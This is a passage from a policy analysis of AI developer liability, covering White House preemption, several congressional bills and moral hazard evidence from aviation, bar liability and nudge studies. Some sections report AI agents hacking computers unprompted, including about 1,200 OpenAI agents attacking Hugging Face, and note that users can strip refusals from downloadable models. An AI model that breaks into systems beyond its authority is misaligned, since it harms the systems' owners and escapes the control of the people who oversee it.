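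The clause is part of a plan to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The plan would also bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House calls inherently interstate, and from unduly burdening people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it. States could still enforce general laws against developers and users, including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They could also use zoning to decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. The plan would also leave states free to enforce their bans on child abuse images, including images made by AI.

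Developers have no such protection today. According to Hyperdimensional, ordinary liability law covers software unless a statute exempts it, and none does. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, thought the clause could lead to a shield like gun makers' immunity or Section 230.

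### The clause and the gun makers' immunity

| Feature | Gun makers' immunity (PLCAA) | White House clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun by the person suing or a third party | A third party's "unlawful conduct" involving a model |
| Who loses a claim | Almost any plaintiff, public or private | States, and perhaps private plaintiffs who rely on state law |
| What it blocks | Civil suits for damages, fines or court orders | "Penalizing" the developer, with no definition |
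| Criminal charges against the maker | Still possible | Perhaps barred for states, still possible for the federal government |
| Exceptions | Six, written into the act | None of its own, but states keep their general laws |
| Defect claims | Allowed unless a deliberate criminal act fired the gun | No mention |

Much depends on what "penalize" covers. If it covers only fines and prosecutions, Florida could not charge OpenAI as an accomplice to murder, but Tiru Chabba's widow could still sue the company for damages. If it also covers damages under state law, she could lose her claim because the man accused of killing her husband broke the law. In a 2008 medical device case, the Supreme Court held that state damages claims can amount to a state "requirement", which federal law may preempt. But money that compensates a widow is harder to describe as a penalty than punitive damages would be.

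In one respect, the clause could protect AI developers more than the gun act protects gun makers. The gun act covers only civil and administrative proceedings, so prosecutors can still charge a gun maker if they can prove it took part in a crime. The clause doesn't exclude criminal cases, and a criminal conviction is the clearest example of a penalty.

It is also unclear how the clause fits with the general laws that states would keep. Florida's law on aiding a crime applies to everyone, so Florida could say it was only enforcing a general law against OpenAI. OpenAI could answer that the state was penalizing it for Ikner's conduct. The White House doesn't say which principle should take precedence, so Congress would have to decide or leave it to the courts.

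Under the White House plan, a general state law is more likely to survive than one written for AI developers, which could be overridden because it regulates AI development. States would therefore lose the method New York used to get around gun makers' immunity, which was to write a law specifically for that industry.

A victim suing over a defect would argue that the developer is liable for its own design, not for the user's actions. The parents in the Snapchat case won with a similar argument about Section 230, but the Adames family lost under the gun act. Whether AI victims could make the argument depends on wording that nobody has written yet.

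The clause could also mean that a state weakens its own safeguards by creating new offences for users. Suppose a state fines developers whose models produce bikini pictures of real people without their consent, and making such a picture is lawful. The clause doesn't protect the developer, because the user has done nothing unlawful. If the state then makes it a crime to create the picture, the clause may bar the fine. This is the same problem as with guns in Kansas, except that many states are still writing their AI offences, so more new offences could trigger the clause. The fine might not survive even if the picture stays lawful, because anyone can lawfully make one with ordinary editing software, and a developer could call the required filter an undue burden on lawful use. Together, the two principles leave a state little room to act outside child protection and its general laws.

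The clause applies only when a third party has acted unlawfully, so it offers a developer no obvious protection when an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack. Cooper and colleagues noted that the White House said little about AI that acts without human authority. By the autumn, Congress was most worried about this kind of harm.

### Bills that would make developers pay

Congress had dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The proposals in this table deal most directly with developers' duties, and none appears to have become law by early December.

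| Proposal | Date | What it would do to developers | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley, Durbin) | September 2025 | Allow product liability claims | Bill |
| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | March 2026 | Allow suits over harm, repeal Section 230 | Discussion draft |
| House draft (Obernolte, Trahan) | June 2026 | Require steps on catastrophic risk, suspend some state laws for three years | Discussion draft |
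| Senate negotiators' draft | September 2026 | Impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, override state AI laws | Draft |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Around October 1, 2026 | Create criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents | Bill |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | October 2026 | Make it easier for third parties to sue | Discussion draft |

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products. A developer would be liable if its failure to take reasonable care was a proximate cause of the harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). A user's crime would therefore protect the developer only if a court treated it as a superseding cause. The bill would also make a deployer, meaning someone who runs the system, liable for deliberately misusing it, so one lawsuit could name both the developer and the deployer.

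The bill's sponsors mostly talk about harm to a product's own users. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, compares a chatbot to a defective toy car that injures the child playing with it. That comparison fits the case of Adam Raine's parents better than that of the Lancaster girls, who were hurt by a product somebody else used.

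Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published her draft two days before the White House framework. The two share many priorities, but the law firm Alston & Bird lists developers' liability, copyright and the repeal of Section 230 among the notable differences. Blackburn's draft would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users and let states and private plaintiffs sue over defective products. A user's crime wouldn't by itself end such a suit. Repealing Section 230 would also expose sites to lawsuits over AI-generated material that users post, and Grindr could not have used the law as a defense against Herrick. Cooper and colleagues report that Blackburn declined to endorse the White House's version.

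The June draft came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Ordinary negligence law doesn't target AI, so a victim of a user's crime could probably still sue under it, but a state law requiring a particular filter would be at risk of being blocked. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

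In October Trahan also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties in this draft are the people who can sue, whereas the third party in the White House clause is the wrongdoer whose conduct protects the developer. The draft is aimed at harm done by AI agents, but it could help someone like Chabba's widow, who isn't a ChatGPT customer and never agreed to its terms. Trahan's two drafts are more compatible than they first seem, since one limits state regulators and the other helps private victims.

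The September draft by Senate negotiators would give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which describes a Reuters report. A duty of care concerns the developer's own conduct, so a user's crime would not normally excuse a developer that had neglected it. The effect on a crime victim would depend on whether she could enforce the duty herself and whether the override applied to ordinary state lawsuits. If only a federal agency could enforce the duty and state suits were barred, she could no longer sue the developer for damages.

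### A bill for operators and developers

The Hawley and Murphy bill is the clearest attempt to address both users and developers. Hawley announced it on September 29, the day before he chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents. Graham (2026) reported on October 1 that the two senators had introduced it, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to set separate liability tests for operators and developers of AI agents. The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) writes in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable protections in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both would face criminal and civil liability,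 and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the US Attorney General.

Suppose a gang tells an agent to break into a hospital's computers. The gang is committing a crime under current law, but the developer probably isn't, because prosecutors have to show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Under the bill, convicting one would not protect the other. The case against the developer would depend mostly on its safeguards. The developer would struggle to deny knowing that its agent could hack, since the leading companies test their models for that ability and publish the results.

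Accounts of the bill differ on how careless a developer would have to be to be liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), which appeared before the bill's details were widely known, says Hawley wanted to hold companies liable for reckless design. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a company that never tested its agent might avoid liability. The "should have known" test that 葉 describes would cover that company. But that test is close to negligence, for which American law seldom sends people to prison, though Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, has said executives could face prison if their products do damage.

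Lawyers disagree about whether Congress needs to change the hacking law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that companies can no longer claim ignorance after several incidents. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring charges under the current law. He also doubted that rewriting it would help, because such laws are supposed to apply the same way to every technology.

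The bill would be hardest to apply to downloadable models. Users can strip out a model's refusals, so a court would have to decide whether protections that anyone can remove were ever reasonable. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they help defenders and let outsiders inspect them. The Future of Life Institute's model state bill makes an exception for altered models. This exception is fair to a developer who built good protections, but it would also excuse one whose protections were easy to remove, unless courts counted that weakness as the developer's fault.

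### The arguments for each side

Supporters of the White House clause can point out that a developer releases the same model in all 50 states. If any state could penalize the developer for a resident's misuse of the model, the strictest state would in effect set the rules for everyone, and an ambitious prosecutor could threaten a company over a crime that nobody at the company wanted. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* warns of a patchwork of confusing, contradictory and costly state laws. The clause would also leave Congress free to impose a strong duty on developers, and someone who wants more safeguards could reasonably accept the clause in exchange for such a duty.

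The White House didn't offer that exchange in general. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and no new regulator. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected that preemption works only if the federal standard is comprehensive enough to replace what states have built, Cooper and colleagues report. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York called the framework "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", according to Common Dreams. More than 50 Republican state lawmakers had already urged the White House on March 3 to stop trying to block state AI laws.

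The best argument for developer liability is that criminal law doesn't deter everyone who misuses AI. Mackenzie Arnold, in a statement to the Senate, argued that liability isn't enough to stop people who already know they are breaking the law, and that developers have the most control over who gets powerful AI. Charging such a user with another offence does little good, but making the developer pay may lead it to build a filter. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) stresses that this incentive works before release, when testing is most useful.

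Victims also need a defendant who can pay, especially when the user is a teenager or a fraudster abroad. The Future of Life Institute's bill would allow joint and several liability across the whole chain of companies behind a model.

Some people who want stricter rules doubt that liability will produce them. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, even though society relies on developers to find them. He prefers rules that apply before release, with checks by government or credible outsiders. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, wanted Congress to adopt strict liability. Strict liability would remove one reason for a company not to look for flaws, because it would owe the same damages whether or not it had found the flaw. The company might still not disclose what it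 found, for fear of publicity.

Reason opposes the AI LEAD Act because it thinks the bill would set back American AI and the economy. At the hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans also emphasised competition with China. This is an argument against burdens on developers in general, whether or not the state punishes users.

### Do lawmakers offer punishment as a substitute?

The White House framework comes closest to what the political channel predicts. In separate sections, it recommends that Congress strengthen law enforcement against AI-assisted impersonation scams and fraud, especially those aimed at older people, and that Congress stop states from penalizing developers for what such criminals do. If Congress adopted both, police would do more about scams, while states would have less power to act against the companies whose models the scammers use.

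But the White House doesn't present one as the reason for the other. It justifies the limits on states by the burden of 50 different standards and the aim of leading the world in AI. It wants both kinds of measure to protect children. It praises the TAKE IT DOWN Act and asks Congress to require AI services that minors are likely to use to add features against sexual exploitation and self-harm. Cooper and colleagues advise companies to consider stronger safeguards if scammers could use their tools, so at least some lawyers don't read the fraud proposal as permission to relax safeguards.

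The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for several kinds of fraud when the offender uses AI. It would also cover people who use AI to impersonate federal officials. It would neither impose a duty on developers nor remove one. A bill like this could still use up the attention Congress has for AI fraud, leaving less for rules on developers, but its text can't show whether that happened.

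Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators at the September hearing argued for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, so that companies would have more reason to prevent harm. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, also back the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims sue companies that host child abuse images. A month after the AI LEAD Act, Hawley introduced the GUARD Act with Murphy and others. It would create crimes for companies whose AI for minors solicits or produces sexual content, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). These bills suggest that their sponsors do not think punishing offenders has solved the problem.

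The subjects of the bills support the political channel better than their sponsors' statements do. The AI LEAD Act followed testimony from parents whose children had died after using chatbots, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*. The Hawley and Murphy bill followed break-ins by companies' own AI agents, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by about 1,200 OpenAI agents. Neither case had an obvious criminal user to blame. Fraud always has one, and the White House and the Lieu and Dunn bill concentrate on the criminal in fraud cases. Perhaps lawmakers turn to the developer mainly when they have nobody else to punish.

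Other factors could also explain the pattern. Children's deaths and rogue agents attract more attention than scams, and hacking by agents needed a new law because the existing one requires a guilty mind. The Senate securities bill that Solowey opposed and the TAKE IT DOWN Act are counterexamples, since both put duties on companies even though there was an offender to punish. Half a dozen bills are too few to establish whether the pattern is real.

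Companies' statements are less revealing than the bills. On September 29, AI executives signed a document at the White House saying that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. President Trump called it "morally binding", so it added no legal liability. OpenAI told Roll Call that it wanted to work with Hawley on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not say in that reply who should pay for harm. The companies did not ask Congress in either statement to punish users instead. xAI came closer when it called for prosecuting individuals in its response to Virginia and Oregon, but it was defending a lawsuit at the time.

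By October the administration was talking much more about making developers pay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. On October 9 his new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but specified no penalty.

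Victims could rely mostly on state law, because negligence and product liability are mainly state matters. The March clause could take away some of that law's protection whenever a user had broken the law. Bessent's position is consistent with the clause only if Congress lets victims keep their claims for damages, or if the administration wants developers to pay for what their agents do but not for what criminals do with them. The White House does not appear to have withdrawn the clause or explained how it fits with Bessent's position. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

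## How moral hazard arguments have been tested

Each case so far involves one company under several pressures at once, so nobody can observe whether xAI would have acted sooner in January 2026 if Musk had not threatened Grok's users.

The choice of cases also biases the evidence. The Glock and xAI cases are known because lawsuits or a scandal made them public. The moral hazard claim predicts that a developer would quietly drop a planned filter because it thought the police were dealing with misuse, which would leave no such public record. Outsiders can also rarely tell whether a company's announced changes have made misuse harder.

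A statistical test avoids some of these problems by comparing many people or places, only some of which face a rule. The German studies of NetzDG made this comparison for platforms' duties, but Germany didn't vary how it punished users. Other researchers have tested parts of the claim in studies of aircraft, bars and climate policy.

### Small aircraft after 1994

Until 1994, an American who crashed in a 40-year-old Cessna could sue Cessna over its design. That year, the General Aviation Revitalization Act ended makers' liability for accidents in aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they were more than 18 years old. About 65% of the fleet was already that old, so most owners immediately lost the right to sue the maker.

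Both the maker and the owner can make a crash less likely, but making one pay more of the losses gives the other less reason to take care. Suppose an extra inspection costs the owner $1,000 and prevents $1,500 of expected losses. An owner who bears all the losses will pay for it. If the maker has to cover half of them, the inspection saves the owner only $750, so he skips it. If the maker pays a share s of each loss, the owner saves only 1 − s of the losses his care prevents, and the maker saves only s of the losses its design prevents. Raising s makes the maker more careful and the owner less careful, so accidents could go up or down. This problem, which economists call double moral hazard, usually makes the maker's response impossible to separate from the owner's.

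Old aircraft make it possible. The maker settled the design at least 18 years earlier and can't change it on the plane's eighteenth birthday, so a sudden change in accidents at that age should come from owners and pilots. (A maker can still send out safety warnings, and it has less reason to do so once it is immune. But that would push accidents up.)

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that an aircraft's chance of having an accident fell by about 13.6% when its maker's liability ended. An earlier version of the paper (2008), which explains the method in detail, put the fall at about 11.5%. Helland and Tabarrok drew 20,000 aircraft, half of which had been in an accident, from federal records for 1982 to 2003, and weighted the two halves to match the whole fleet. About 7.4 aircraft in every 1,000 had an accident each year, and ending liability cut that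 by roughly 0.8.

They reached this figure in two ways. One compared aircraft over 18 with younger ones, before and after 1994, and gave an estimate of 11.2%. The other used only the years after the act, followed planes as they turned 18, and gave 11.6%. When they treated the act as if it had passed in 1987, they found no fall, which makes it less likely that planes get safer at 18 for some other reason. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a fall of about 15%, but that result could be due to chance.

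Owners seem to have flown less and taken more care. The share of older aircraft in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two thirds from a low level. Helland and Tabarrok could measure precautions only from the records of planes that crashed, and careful owners are presumably rare among those. So they focused on crashes that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, because careful and careless pilots should have these about equally often. In those crashes, more of the pilots had worn seat belts, filed flight plans and had their planes inspected within the year.

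The claim about lives saved is weaker. The 2008 version estimated 58 fewer deaths a year by assuming that fatal accidents fell as much as other kinds. But its breakdown found a fall only in minor accidents, which seldom kill anyone, and Helland and Tabarrok doubted that fall because it was so large. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, which summarizes the published paper, reports that major accidents without a mechanical failure also declined.

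This is good evidence that people take more care when they bear more of the cost. But it concerns users who take less care because the maker will pay, whereas the claim about AI is that makers take less care because the state punishes users. The study is convincing because it holds the design fixed, but for the same reason it can't show how hard makers work on design. Comparing new planes from before and after 1994 wouldn't help much either, since makers were still liable for the first 18 years of a plane's life.

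The result also doesn't count for much against making AI developers pay for misuse. Pilots could take less care because they or their families could claim compensation. A man who makes fake nudes of a colleague gets nothing when the developer compensates her, so the developer's liability gives him no reason to be less careful. The politics also differ, because the pilots were giving up their own claims. Their associations lobbied hard for the 1994 act because they wanted makers to start building planes again and thought that was worth more than the right to sue. Under the gun makers' immunity, and perhaps under the White House clause on AI, the people who lose their claims include strangers who never bought the product.

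### When liability keeps people in old planes

Liability can also make a product more dangerous by raising its price. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that the cost of liability in the small aircraft industry rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which have higher rates of crashes and deaths.

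The 90% figure is hard to accept in full, because fuel prices and interest rates rose sharply around 1980 and would have reduced plane sales anyway. The accident figure measures only the effect of age. If liability made new planes safer, that gain should be subtracted from the figure, but neither pair of researchers estimated it.

In Hay and Spier's model, a higher price drives away harmless buyers. The people who bought homebuilt planes resemble them, but they moved to something worse. Similarly, if liability made hosted image models expensive or quick to refuse requests, some customers would move to downloadable models that have no filter. The ageing effect applies less well to AI, because a developer that hosts its model can replace it for everyone on the same day.

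### Bars and drunk drivers

A drunk driver who kills someone commits a crime in every American state. In most states, the victim's family can also sue the bar that served him if the staff knew or should have known he was drunk, or if he was under age. This is called dram shop liability. A few states don't have it, and others adopted it at different times, so researchers can test whether it helps to hold a second party responsible when the first is already criminally liable.

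In 2011 Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, in *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives*, reviewed 11 studies of the question.

| Outcome | Studies | Change where bars are liable |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol-related road deaths | 6 | Median fall of 6.4%, range 3.7% to 11.3% |
| All road deaths | 2 | Median fall of 4.8% |
| Road deaths among under-age drinkers | 4 | Falls of 2.2% to 13.0% |
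| Binge drinking, as people reported it | 2 | Falls of 1.2% and 2.4%, which could be chance |

About 13,000 Americans a year were dying in alcohol-related crashes at the time, so 6.4% of them would be roughly 800 people. Scherer, Fell and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Dram Shop, Responsible Beverage Service Training, and State Alcohol Control*, looked only at drinking drivers under 21. They credited dram shop laws with saving 64 lives and laws on training bar staff with saving 83, although fewer states had the training laws.

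Ten of the 11 studies compared states over time, controlling for factors such as beer taxes, income and other drinking laws. The other, by Wagenaar and Holder, examined the effects of two lawsuits that families filed against Texas bars in 1983 and 1984. It compared nighttime single-vehicle crashes, which are especially likely to involve alcohol, in Texas and the 47 other mainland states. Such crashes fell about 6.5% in Texas after the first suit and a further 5.3% after the second. The Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption*, which tabulates the studies, reports that the fall began when the families filed, probably because the publicity alarmed bar owners, and that part of it then wore off.

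The evidence has several weaknesses. The studies mostly cover the same states in the 1980s and early 1990s, and most take their death counts from the same federal database, so six similar results are much weaker evidence than six independent ones. States were also raising the drinking age and toughening drunk-driving laws in those years. They didn't adopt bar liability at random either. *Deterring Drunk Driving* is a study of why some states go further than others, and a state worried enough about drunk driving to make bars liable may be improving in other ways. In the late 1990s many states capped what bars could owe or made claims harder to prove, so the effect may be smaller now. Many bars also carry insurance, which could weaken the deterrent, though Rammohan and colleagues found no evidence either way.

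Older studies of this kind also often used states that adopted a law early as the comparison group for states that adopted it late. If a law's effect grows over time, the early adopters are still improving, which makes the law look less effective in the late adopters than it was. Economists now have methods that avoid this problem. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2023) re-estimated the effect of seatbelt laws and still found that the stricter kind cut deaths among vehicle occupants by 5% to 9%, while results for the weaker kind depended on the choice of model. The bar studies could hold up equally well, but a similar check would be useful.

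Punishing drivers more heavily has been less successful at reducing deaths. *Not a Sip* (Ramasco, 2025) examined zero-tolerance laws, which states adopted at different times, and found no sizable fall in road deaths and a rise in injuries. *The Effects of Increasing Penalties in Drunk Driving Laws* (García-Echalar and Rau, 2020) found that a 2014 Chilean law requiring at least a year in prison for drunk drivers who caused severe injury or death led to a lasting fall in accidents and injuries but no fall in deaths. *Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?* (French and Gumus, 2024) suggests that a stricter alcohol limit may have unintentionally increased hit-and-run deaths, presumably because drunk drivers with more to fear from a breath test are more likely to flee. An AI offence could likewise push some offenders towards anonymous tools.

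These studies used different methods in different decades, so they can only be roughly compared with the bar studies. Frank Sloan and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 1994 by including criminal penalties, civil penalties, alcohol prices and bar liability in the same analysis of deaths from 1982 to 1988. Only bar liability was consistently associated with fewer alcohol-related deaths.

Who can sue also matters. Stout and colleagues (2000) found that where adult drinkers could sue the bar over their own injuries, people were more likely to drink heavily and to drive drunk. This matches what happened with aircraft owners and suggests allowing suits by victims but not by offenders.

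The bar studies show that holding a second party responsible can still be useful when users are punished, but they leave open whether bars serve drunk customers more freely in states that punish drunk drivers harshly. Answering that requires measuring what bars do, as researchers in Michigan and Washington State did by sending in actors who pretended to be drunk and recording how often staff served them. The Michigan team found that police checks on bars cut such service by 14.8% relative to other places, while the Washington team found that it rose by 82.6%. Rammohan and colleagues judged these results too inconsistent to support a conclusion. Neither team compared places with heavier and lighter penalties for drivers.

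### Whether a small measure weakens support for a large one

The political channel depends on what voters and lawmakers think, and psychologists have tested something close to it. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Nick Chater and George Loewenstein (2023) distinguish between changing how individuals behave within a system (the "i-frame") and changing the system itself (the "s-frame"). They argue that researchers' interest in the individual has led public policy astray, partly by drawing attention from taxes and regulation. In a later book on the same theme, they blame companies too. An excerpt from the book, *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, opens with a famous anti-litter advertisement in which an actor in Native American costume paddles through floating rubbish. Companies that sold drinks in throwaway containers backed the group behind the advertisement.

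Richard Thaler, an economist who made "nudges" famous, objected in 2017 that nobody had produced evidence for this kind of worry. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to refuse. Loewenstein and two colleagues responded with six experiments. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, published on Springer Nature Communities, describes how the project began. The larger measure was usually a carbon tax, and the small one was a rule that electricity companies put customers on renewable plans unless they opt out. Some participants could choose only the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments everyone considered both, and the researchers varied which came first.

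| Participants | Larger measure | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| Online, repeat of the above | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% |
| Online, costs of the tax spelled out | Carbon tax | 46% | 38% |
| Online, costs spelled out again | Carbon tax | 45% | 26% |
| Online, nudge about pensions instead | Carbon tax | 44% | 44% |
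| Online, order varied | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| Online, order varied | Bigger state pension scheme | 59% | 41% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | Bigger state pension scheme | 64% | 54% |

The falls in the second, third and last rows could be due to chance, but every related nudge lowered support. The pension nudge didn't lower support for the carbon tax, so people weren't just reluctant to choose two policies. More than half of the graduates had worked on public policy, so the result is harder to dismiss as the reaction of people who had never thought about the subject.

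In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants that the green energy nudge would do little about total emissions. Seeing the nudge first had lowered support for the tax from 70% to 60%, but in this group it was 72%, and support for the nudge didn't fall. If the same is true of crime, telling voters how few offenders the police catch might stop a new offence from reducing their support for duties on developers.

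*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the question of blame. In two experiments, 1,800 people read either about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, or about taxes and mandates. Those who read about policies aimed at individuals were more likely to hold individuals, rather than organisations, responsible for solving the problem. They were also more likely to give money to a charity that educates people than to one that seeks reform.

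Other researchers have not found the effect. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, showed people in Iran and Australia different mixtures of individual and government measures on climate. Whatever the mixture, participants continued to support government policies and assigned more responsibility to governments than to individuals. They also saw little conflict between the two kinds of measure.

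Small groups may explain part of the disagreement. The first Australian and Iranian samples had only about 100 people for each mixture. If the true effect were as large as the average in Loewenstein's climate experiments, a study that small would miss it more than 40% of the time. The second Australian experiment had about 200 people in each group and would miss it only about one time in seven, so its result deserves more weight. The tasks also differed. Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to rate a list of measures, while Loewenstein's participants had to decide whether to put a nudge or a tax into effect, and people may get a satisfaction from having just acted that they don't get from reading a list.

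The wider literature is split. Ghasemi and colleagues cite seven studies that found such an effect, the latest from 2025, and several that didn't. In one, by Sparkman and colleagues (2021), people who recalled their own green behaviour became less supportive of a carbon tax. The effect disappeared and even reversed when they reflected on how that behaviour fitted their values.

None of these experiments was about AI, and the analogy with punishment is loose. A carbon tax costs voters money, which makes a painless alternative tempting. Most voters would barely notice the cost of a safety duty on AI developers, so the temptation should be weaker. But a conviction, unlike an opt-out electricity plan, gives people a culprit, so its effect on blame could be stronger. The mock jurors who moved blame from AI systems to users were deciding who should pay in one case, not choosing laws.

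A survey experiment on AI would be cheap. Participants would read about a school where someone made fake nudes with an app. One group would learn that a court had convicted the culprit, and another that the police hadn't found him. A third would learn about the conviction and that police solve few such cases. Everyone would then say whether the app's maker should have to block such pictures. If support fell from 70% to 55%, as in the first climate experiment, about 160 people in each group would normally be enough to detect it. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 in each group.

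### What a direct test would look like

Such a survey would show what people say, but a test of the whole claim has to look at laws, lawsuits and safeguards. American states offer the best chance to run that test, because they began punishing users for sexual deepfakes in different years, starting in 2019. Researchers could compare states just after they created an offence with states that hadn't yet done so, as Ramasco did with drunk driving. The explanations in this debate predict different results for that comparison.

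| Explanation | What should happen after a state starts punishing users |
|---|---|
| Legal channel | Judges dismiss more suits against makers because of the user's offence |
| Economic channel | Misuse falls, and makers then weaken safeguards or add them later |
| Political channel | The state passes fewer laws on makers than similar states without the offence |
| Complement | The state sees more suits and laws against makers, and makers keep more logs and check more identities |

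Lawsuits and bills are fairly easy to count, but a researcher would have to read each law closely. One state may punish only sharing a fake while another also punishes making it, and some laws on users include duties for companies. The researcher would also need to look at arrests, because an offence that police never enforce can't reduce misuse, although it might still satisfy legislators.

Measuring safeguards is harder. Testers could adapt the method that used actors pretending to be drunk. They would send every tool the same requests each month and record how many it refuses. They could use photographs of adults who have agreed to take part. They would need accounts and internet connections in each state, because some sites block visitors from particular states.

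Most developers, however, offer the same model in all 50 states. If OpenAI weakened a filter because of a Texas law, the filter would be weaker in Vermont too, and comparing the two states would not reveal the effect. Researchers can compare tools instead. A site that gets 60% of its visitors from states where misuse is an offence has lost more of its potential customers to fear of prosecution than one that gets 20%. If punishing users weakens safeguards through the economic channel, the first site's safeguards should weaken more as new laws take effect.

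Legislatures that are quick to punish users are probably quick to regulate companies as well, as California's did both. This would make the two kinds of law seem to reinforce each other even if each reduced support for the other. Researchers can address this by looking for delays unrelated to lawmakers' opinions. The Texas legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so a scandal that breaks just after its session can't lead to a Texas law for about 18 months, while states that meet every year can act sooner.

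There may also be too few laws to detect an effect. Suppose that 25 states punish users and 25 don't, and that a state in the second group has a 10% chance each year of passing a law on toolmakers. Suppose also that punishing users halves that chance, which would be a large effect. Over three years, the states that punish users would pass about four such laws and the others about seven or eight. Chance alone would produce a gap that big about a quarter of the time. Counting introduced bills would give larger numbers, but legislators introduce many bills only to attract attention.

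Most of the necessary data are missing. Developers know how many people tried to misuse their models and how many succeeded, but they seldom publish either figure. Prosecutors who charge someone with harassment or possession of abuse images may not record that the defendant used AI. There is no common record of when each company added, weakened or removed a filter. Florida's subpoena may produce one for OpenAI's policies on threats, but it would cover only a little over two years.

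Some past safeguards can still be tested. Anyone who kept a copy of an image model that its developer published in 2022 can check what it refuses, but a hosted model that has since been withdrawn can be tested only if its developer kept it. Most states had passed their deepfake offences by May 2025, before anyone was sending the same requests to every tool every month. States are still deciding whether to create other offences, including for impersonating people with AI, so testers who started now could have measurements from before those laws take effect.
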